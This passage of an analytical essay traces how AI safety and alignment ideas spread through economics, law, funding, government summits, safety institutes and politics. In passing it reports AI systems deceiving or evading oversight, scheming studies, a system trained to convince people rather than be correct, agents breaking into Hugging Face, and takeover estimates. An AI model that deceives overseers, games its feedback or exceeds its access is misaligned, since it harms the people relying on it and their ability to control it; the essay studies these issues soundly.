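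Jones himself read more widely in the AI safety literature. His 2023 working paper has 29 references, ten of them by people associated with AI safety or effective altruism, including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord. Eleven of the 29 (38 percent) are about catastrophe, existential risk or alignment. Among the works that cite Jones, the comparable share is 24 percent, or 41 percent if the three works whose subject is unclear are included. With such small numbers, the difference might easily disappear.

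Jones cites only one work on technical alignment, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, and mentions it in a single sentence as an overview of how the danger from AI could arise. Economists have therefore taken up the argument that AI might kill everyone, but barely any of the research on how to prevent that. This helps to explain why Jones had to guess how much safety spending would achieve.

A citation by itself is weak evidence of influence. An economist writing about how companies use AI to set prices might cite Jones once, in the introduction, to show that AI is important. Citations in the four papers about extinction, superintelligence and control of AGI are better evidence, because their subjects are close to his.

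Citation lists also miss some of the people who used Jones's work most. On LessWrong, harsimony's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024) proposed changes to the equations within months of the working paper, and Tom Houlden extended the model for effective altruists a few weeks later. Neither post appears in RePEc. Counts of citations and co-authors also leave out the comments for which Jones thanked Houlden and two others who work on AI risk, Tom Davidson and Charlotte Siegmann, in the 2023 paper.

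### Lawyers, philosophers and their co-authors

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for Gabriel Weil's article on tort law, or to have sorted the many works that cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by discipline. Bareis and colleagues call Bostrom a prominent figure of reference, but they don't count the references. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, sorts the most cited articles on AI safety by country, not by discipline. It found that 58 percent of them had American authors and 20 percent had Chinese authors.

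Citations would measure only part of Weil's influence. He wants legislators and judges to change the law, and they could adopt his proposal without citing him. Other lawyers have at least answered him in detail, which shows more engagement than many footnotes citing him would.

Jones and Weil wrote their main papers alone. Growiec and Daron Acemoglu each wrote with another economist, and Cullen O'Keefe proposed law-following AI with three other legal scholars. The outsiders whose ideas were tested in experiments worked with computer scientists. Hadfield worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later helped to test contracts between AI systems, and Askell had colleagues at Anthropic who could train a model and measure the results.

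These few cases suggest that an economist can adopt the catastrophic-risk argument after reading a few books, whereas giving alignment researchers a new method usually requires a collaborator, though anyone who wants to train a model needs someone who knows how. A network of co-authors is therefore a better guide to who has influenced alignment methods than to who has been influenced by the risk argument.

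### Did distance from universities cost the field scrutiny?

The AI safety community developed largely outside universities, and some of its members now think this has hurt it. In Transformer, Celia Ford argues that the community's ideas get too little scrutiny, that its research is concentrated on a few topics, and that many outsiders distrust the results.

In one of Ford's examples, researchers in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, often reinvent existing methods because they ignore academic conferences. In another, a different group of researchers criticises studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers. They compare these studies to the ape language research of about 50 years ago, and warn that scientists who expect to find a behaviour can read too much into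 what they see. They want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who helped describe gradual disempowerment, has asked colleagues outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. They said they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write machine learning papers, and are too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because people who give it can't know what they would learn from talking to others.

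Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. In the early years, it might have been hard to find a reviewer who took the question of how to control a superintelligence seriously.

Defenders of the community's publishing habits mostly argue that speed matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in AI. Someone who expects AGI within two years will not want to spend much of that time on formatting and revisions. Forum posts are free to read and can attract detailed criticism within days.

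That is a good reason to publish before peer review, but not to skip review altogether. Machine learning researchers post their papers online first, and many then submit them to a conference. AI safety researchers could do the same and lose little time.

A more serious reply is that peer review in computer science often works badly. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and so many overworked academics now hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has publicly condemned the practice. The two studies of AI risk offer some support for this. If Bareis and colleagues are right, 81 papers passed peer review and many still contained claims that their authors couldn't support. Roytburg and Miller's confusion of papers with authors also remained in the published version.

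Who reviews the papers matters at least as much. An economist reviewing a paper like Jones's can check the utility function, but probably knows no better than Jones whether alignment research works. The most useful criticism in Ford's article comes from neighbouring fields, such as language technology, whose members know the methods and don't necessarily share the community's fears. Alignment researchers would gain more from such readers than from more citations in economics journals.

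Not everyone who left the universities became independent. Many safety researchers work for AI companies. Unlike university reviewers, the people who check papers there have a product to protect, and they may care more about publicity than accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's research for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI will be than about its dangers.

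Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the AI safety research she describes. The shared funding makes her criticism somewhat more credible, since it gave her a reason to go easy on the field.

The isolation she describes is already decreasing. Saphra says that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Roytburg and Miller found 510 safety and ethics papers at conferences in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. Reviewers with no connection to the original circle are therefore probably reading much more of this work than they used to.

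## What funders, institutes and summits put on their agendas

In 2015, a few rich donors paid for alignment research. Governments have since set up their own institutes, and at four summits they have tried to agree on what the dangers are.

### Events and grants

A dataset compiled in 2026 lists 323 events in the history of AI safety, such as grants, papers and new organisations, from 2005 to June 2026. The category "foundations and strategy", which covers the mathematical theory of ideal agents and philosophical work like Nick Bostrom's, accounts for 67 percent of the events up to 2013 but 6 percent of those since 2024. The share for technical safety has risen to about 60 percent.

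The number of events on the original philosophical questions has barely fallen, from six in the period up to 2013 to about five in the latest period. Their share fell from 67 percent to 6 percent because the total number of events grew from nine to 82, leaving out grants.

The compiler warns that these counts reflect how much was collected more than how much happened. The compiler searched original announcements in detail for recent years, but much of the early record comes from retrospectives, which leave more out. The compiler also says that any explanation of why one line of work grew and another faded is interpretation.

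The grant figures have to be read with almost as much care, because they leave out 2019, the year Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University. Recorded grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. If the Georgetown grant were spread evenly over its five years, it would add $11 million a year, enough to put governance ahead of technical safety in 2023.

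The compiler also finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but that can only be true of recent years. Over the whole period, philanthropies account for about $415 million of the $764 million in itemised grants, governments for $339 million and companies for $9 million. Some of the government figures are also budgets that have not been fully spent. Canada's covers five years and Australia's four. Pledges can also far exceed payments. The Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but the dataset lists only $18.7 million in grants to named recipients before FTX collapsed.

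The contribution Open Philanthropy reported making to the 2015 grant programme matches the $1.19 million that the dataset records for its technical safety spending that year. For 2024, the dataset records about $28 million, taken from the grants database, but Open Philanthropy put the figure at about $50 million.

Much of the government money pays for testing models. In the dataset, evaluations account for $96.7 million, about $76 million of which funds the Canadian, Australian and American institutes and the EU's AI Office. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon are useful, but they reveal little about whether the model pursues the goals its makers intended. Two British programmes are closer to alignment research. ARIA, a government research agency, has about $74 million for "Safeguarded AI", and the Alignment Project has roughly $34 million. Together, the two programmes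 make up just under a third of the government total.

### Four summits

Governments first agreed on a description of the danger in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British government told Parliament that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing.

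The same declaration describes fairness, bias, privacy and human rights as critically important. The governments promised to support a research network on the safety of the most advanced models, but did not single out alignment.

The following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They said that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They listed this alongside help with chemical and biological weapons, and acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". They also planned to identify the point at which such risks become severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit. But safety was now one of three headings, alongside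 innovation and inclusivity, both in this statement and in the leaders' declaration published by the UK Government.

The final statement of the next summit, the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, contains no such proposals. In it, the signatories praise the two earlier summits for their work on safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". Their priorities include wider access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets, the future of work, and energy use, which they say no earlier summit had discussed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed but the United States and Britain did not.

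Both endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science and economic growth. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations that had endorsed it when it came out, and the official list now has 92.

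| Text | Endorsed by | Loss of control | Alignment research | What stands beside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Only safety research in general | Misuse, hacking, biotechnology, bias, privacy |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes, in most detail | Only safety research in general | Chemical and biological weapons, innovation, inclusivity |
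| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Access, jobs, energy, market concentration |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | No | No | Skills, growth, science, energy efficiency |

Governments probably dropped loss of control more because of the hosts' priorities than to win more signatures. France and India both wanted to talk about who would benefit from AI, and many of the countries that joined later have no company that could build a dangerous model, so access to the technology is a more immediate problem for them. The 2015 open letter had won over sceptics by leaving out extinction, but the summits had less need for such a compromise, because China and the United States had both accepted the stronger wording at Bletchley.

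The Paris agenda has much in common with what Daron Acemoglu and other economists have asked for, but that doesn't prove they influenced it. Governments could have put jobs on the agenda because voters worry about them.

### The scientific report narrows its scope

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the evidence, led by Yoshua Bengio. In his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), he stressed that experts agreed on some points and disagreed on others, especially about future systems. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), lists Acemoglu as a contributor and covers bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as the dangers of advanced systems.

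The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), omits those four subjects. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves broader concerns to others, including a new UN scientific panel. The scientists narrowed their agenda while the summits were widening theirs, although India planned to showcase the scientists' work at its summit.

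Loss of control is one of eight risks in the 2026 edition, and its eight-page section is the longest. The others are criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, the labour market, and human autonomy. The edition kept the labour market, which economists study, but dropped a subject that matters most to the AI ethics community.

Bengio and colleagues add to the evidence that badly chosen rewards can give a system the wrong goal. In one experiment, feedback from people made a system better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

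Bengio and colleagues add that whether a misaligned system does serious harm depends on where people use it, including how important the systems it interacts with are, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot with a bad goal can do less damage than an agent with access to a cloud computing platform.

They call alignment an "open scientific problem" and describe several lines of research on it, including examining a model's internal workings and using some AI systems to supervise others. But they make no policy recommendations, so they don't ask anyone to fund this research. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Their evidence stops before December 2025, more than seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

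Some people in the AI safety community think the reviewers are too timid. When Bengio announced an update in October 2025, the campaigner Connor Leahy called it disheartening that superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control were absent. In the foreword to that update (*International AI Safety Report 2025*), Bengio (2025) does list "oversight of AI systems themselves" as one of three areas with new challenges. That phrase is close to loss of control, but a minister unfamiliar with the argument might not make the connection.

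The review involved people who seldom write papers together. Its senior advisers for 2026 included Acemoglu, Alondra Nelson, Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Tom Davidson helped write it. The final text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, but Acemoglu and Nelson had both criticised the safety debate and still advised on its main official summary.

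### Safety institutes change their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

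In Britain, the ethicists' subjects lost the most from the change of name. Alignment researchers also had reason to worry, because neither new name contains the word "safety", but the British institute started the Alignment Project after the change. It also tests models for hacking skills, and in April 2026 it reported the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The American instruction to focus on demonstrable risks is less favourable to alignment research, because in 2025 it was much easier to demonstrate that a model could write malicious code than that one might escape its makers' control. An institute that waits until a risk can be demonstrated will study loss of control late, which defeats the purpose of the research if loss of control can't be reversed.

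### What makes people act

While governments were dropping loss of control from summit declarations, some campaigners decided to talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three of the four lead researchers work either on communicating the risks of AI at the Seismic Foundation or on European policy at the Centre for Future Generations, so they were looking for a message that would get people to act.

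In October 2025, 1,063 people took a survey comparing 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

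Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. But three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one odd message about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the whole mental health theme. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. The method compares messages only with each other, so the existential risk messages could rank last and still move some people to act.

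Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to build support on the issues of jobs and children, then turn that support into demand for measures against AI risks generally. That might work for a law that slows development or requires outside audits. It is less likely to work for alignment research, because an age limit can satisfy a parent worried about a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

Other groups recruited new people to deliver the same message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a programme in Berkeley, California, that taught people who make videos about romance novels or climate change to talk about AI. For a decade, donors had mostly paid to persuade elite institutions. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and similar material. Jeffrey Ladish, who had founded a research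 organisation to study how AI can evade control, had decided that there was now plenty of such research but too few people to explain it. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money flowing to opposing camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

### Extinction enters politics

The original argument reached a very large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post received over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and that most of them could then die.

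This doesn't refute the message test. People may read about extinction with horror and do nothing, and Axios points out that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. But the test used anonymous slogans, while Coxon gave up a job. Repeating the test now with the same messages, but attributing some to people who build AI, would show how much the speaker matters.

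Politicians had begun to talk about the danger before that. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, counts 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. That number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. The essay estimates that about three members are prepared to push for safety even if it hurts them politically.

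The same essay reports a bleaker count from a United Nations consultation on AI. Of 1,534 written submissions, 518 mention "cyber", 32 mention biological risk, 15 mention "superintelligence" and one mentions "takeover". Searching for single words misses submissions that make the same point differently, but the essay also finds that fewer than 1 percent mention existential risks explicitly. Some omissions are deliberate. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to another consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading.

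The essay, written by the head of an advocacy organisation who admits to a personal stake, concludes that more advocacy would do more good than more research. It relies on estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 45 percent if companies carried on much as now and about 7 percent under a strong international agreement. He has since narrowed the gap between the two estimates. Part of the benefit of an agreement comes from giving technical researchers time to apply their work, so advocacy without alignment research would achieve much less than the estimates imply.

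Two documents from 2026 show what people who accept at least part of the argument want. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. In September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the title is less alarming than it sounds. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

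The letter's main request would give alignment researchers time, and the accord could create demand for their work if auditors want to know whether a model deceives its supervisors, rather than checking only passwords and paperwork. Those auditors would need a test for deception, which alignment researchers are trying to build.

### Did the wider agenda cost alignment money?

In the dataset, the annual total for AI safety from Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder, fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $46 million in 2023. Over the same two years, its recorded governance grants rose from $3.6 million to $18.4 million. These figures may suggest a shift toward governance, but one large grant can change a year's total. The $43.2 million recorded for 2017, for example, includes $30 million for OpenAI, which few people would now count as funding for safety research.

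Research output grew regardless, from 351 AI safety papers posted in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, by the dataset's most careful count, which includes each paper only once. Those papers aren't all about alignment, but the growth is too large for grants alone to explain. Researchers posted 657 papers in 2025 on what happens inside models, yet the dataset lists only about $1 million in grants for that work over the whole period. Companies such as Anthropic pay for much of this work themselves, and lists of grants don't include their spending.

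Government money is the best evidence that the wider agenda helped. Most of it would never have gone to the alignment researchers philanthropists favour, so spending it on evaluations took no funding from alignment. Britain also shows that a government can start with an interest in testing and go on to fund alignment. But Britain announced the funding for its taskforce on advanced models before any of the summits, so the summit declarations did not prompt that funding.

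To find out whether governance displaced alignment at a funder, someone would need its list of rejected proposals. Suppose a funder turns down $5 million of alignment proposals that its reviewers judged good enough to fund, then starts a governance programme and turns down $20 million of such proposals the next year. That would suggest displacement, unless the funder had received many more good proposals. If it was already funding every good alignment proposal it received, the governance programme took no money from alignment.

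For governments, one could compare spending before and after some countries put loss of control on their agendas with spending over the same period in similar countries that did not, using money paid out instead of budgets announced. There are too few such countries for a firm answer. The funders' records would be more informative. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute disclosed how much money applicants had asked for, but not how many of the rejected proposals had been worth funding.
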